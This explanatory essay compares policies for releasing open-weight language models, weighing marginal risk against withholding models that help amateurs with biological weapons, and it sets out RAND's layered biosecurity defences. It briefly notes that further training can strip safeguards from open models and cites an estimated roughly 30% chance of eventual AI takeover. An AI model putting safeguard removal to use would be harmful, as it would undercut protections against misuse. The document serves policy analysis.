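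Developers have no common standard for deciding whether a model is safe to release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They want developers to base releases on demonstrated safety. They accept that size is no longer a perfect measure of risk but still treat it as a rough one, because much larger models are often more capable. They argue against judging all open models alike, since some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others.

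### Judging a release by the risk it adds

Developers can base release decisions on how much a new model adds to what people can already download, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If an equally capable model is already public, withholding another prevents little harm and deprives researchers and businesses of something useful. CBS News reports that in July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

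By this standard, a small model that reasons well and knows little would almost always pass, because larger models with public weights already hold more facts and reason at least as well on most tasks. The exception is a small model with an ability that previously required more powerful hardware. Someone with one home computer can't run a 500B model in its original form, so for that person the fair comparison is with other small models. A developer that compares its 4B model only with the largest open models could miss an increase in risk.

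The main objection, which OpenAI's own researchers raised, is that small increases can add up. If every new model may beat the best existing one by two points on a test of hazardous capabilities, ten releases can add twenty points without any of them breaking the rule. Developers could avoid this by comparing every release with the open models available on a fixed date. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* raises the further objection that the company sets the standard itself, without outside oversight.

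Another difficulty is that not all developers do the comparison. Transformer notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable evaluations. Any careful developer can take this as proof that its own restraint would achieve nothing.

### Holding back models that help amateurs

Others think developers should not publish a model above a certain level of danger, whatever other models are available. Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't. Anthropic has taken a softer line and supports open models that lack dangerous capabilities, according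 to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*.

Greenblatt's 2025 estimate is the clearest numerical support for this position. He considered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make biological weapons. He guessed that publishing the weights of such models would cause around 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. In most years the release would cause no deaths, but it would slightly raise the chance of a pandemic that killed millions.

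He estimated that COVID-19 killed about 30 million people and that the added chance of a similar pandemic is somewhat more than 0.1% a year. A chance of exactly 0.1% gives 30,000 expected deaths a year, and reaching 100,000 takes a chance of about 0.33%. Pandemics worse than COVID-19 may explain part of the difference, because he expects most of the harm to come from rare, extreme events.

The estimate assumes that enough people with at least a little competence want to carry out such an attack. Greenblatt considers their number very uncertain and thinks publicity after an early incident could increase it. He also assumes that defences such as DNA-synthesis screening remain weak, that nobody has already published the weights of a comparable model, and that companies guard their hosted models well. If a comparable open model already exists, another release adds fewer deaths.

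If each death is valued at $1 million to $10 million, the expected harm is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of publishing the weights exceed those of selling access by that much. Yet he doesn't campaign against such releases, because he thinks open models help outside researchers study how to keep AI under human control. He puts the chance that AI systems eventually take over at roughly 30%, and thinks even a modest reduction in that risk probably outweighs the deaths. Someone who thinks a takeover is much less likely, or that open models do little for safety research, could accept his estimate of the deaths and conclude that developers should withhold the weights.

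A small model that reasons well but knows little should be tested with documents and with a search engine, because amateurs can easily give it either one. A low closed-book score would not show how much the model helps them with those resources. It should also be tested after further training, because an amateur can download a version that somebody else has trained. If the model significantly helps amateurs under any of these conditions, its weights should not be released, however few parameters it has. Otherwise, this position gives no reason to withhold them.

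Small models could arguably be treated more leniently. One reply to Greenblatt claimed that safety researchers mostly use open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, so publishing only small models would preserve most of the research benefit. Small models would also probably become able to help amateurs later than large ones. The reply added that developers would lose little by filtering virology out of a small model's training data, because customers who want broad knowledge choose a larger model. Greenblatt wants developers to filter out virology data and support screening of DNA orders if they publish a model able to help amateurs.

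### Putting the main defences elsewhere

Steph Guerra and her colleagues at RAND start from the premise that safeguards inside open models are weak. They tested several open models, and Guerra told RAND that their abilities were "quite comparable" to those of the leading closed ones. She considers safeguards that survive tampering ideal but doubts that anyone will ever fully achieve them, so she wants obstacles at every stage of an attack.

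RAND (2026) published a strategy in August with nine measures. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, partly through safeguards for open models. One expands the screening of customers and orders for biological materials. Three aim to deter attacks by providing early warning, tracing outbreaks to their source and responding quickly. Two detect misuse by monitoring how people use AI and sharing warning signs. The strategy is designed for disasters at least ten times the scale of COVID-19 (Guerra, *Biosecurity in the AI Era*, RAND, 2026).

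DNA-synthesis screening is the easiest of these measures to connect with small models. Companies that make DNA to order check whether a requested sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. The check works the same way whether the customer got advice from a 3B model, a 1,000B model or a textbook, so it would still work if the knowledge a small model lacks turned out to be easy to add.

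On this view, whether to release a small model that reasons well but knows little is a secondary question. Testing is still useful because restricting dangerous information is part of the strategy, but the result matters less if other defences are strong. Guerra thinks model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not slow a state with a weapons programme. A model's lack of knowledge would probably also hinder an isolated person more than an organised group, which could assemble documents and pay for further training.

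These defences have gaps too. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists of dangerous sequences will not be enough once people can easily design new organisms, and that efforts to extend the lists could quickly fall behind. RAND expects some safeguards to take years to build, and several to lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. Monitoring AI use can't cover a model that runs on someone's own computer, and screening DNA orders does nothing to prevent hacking or fraud.
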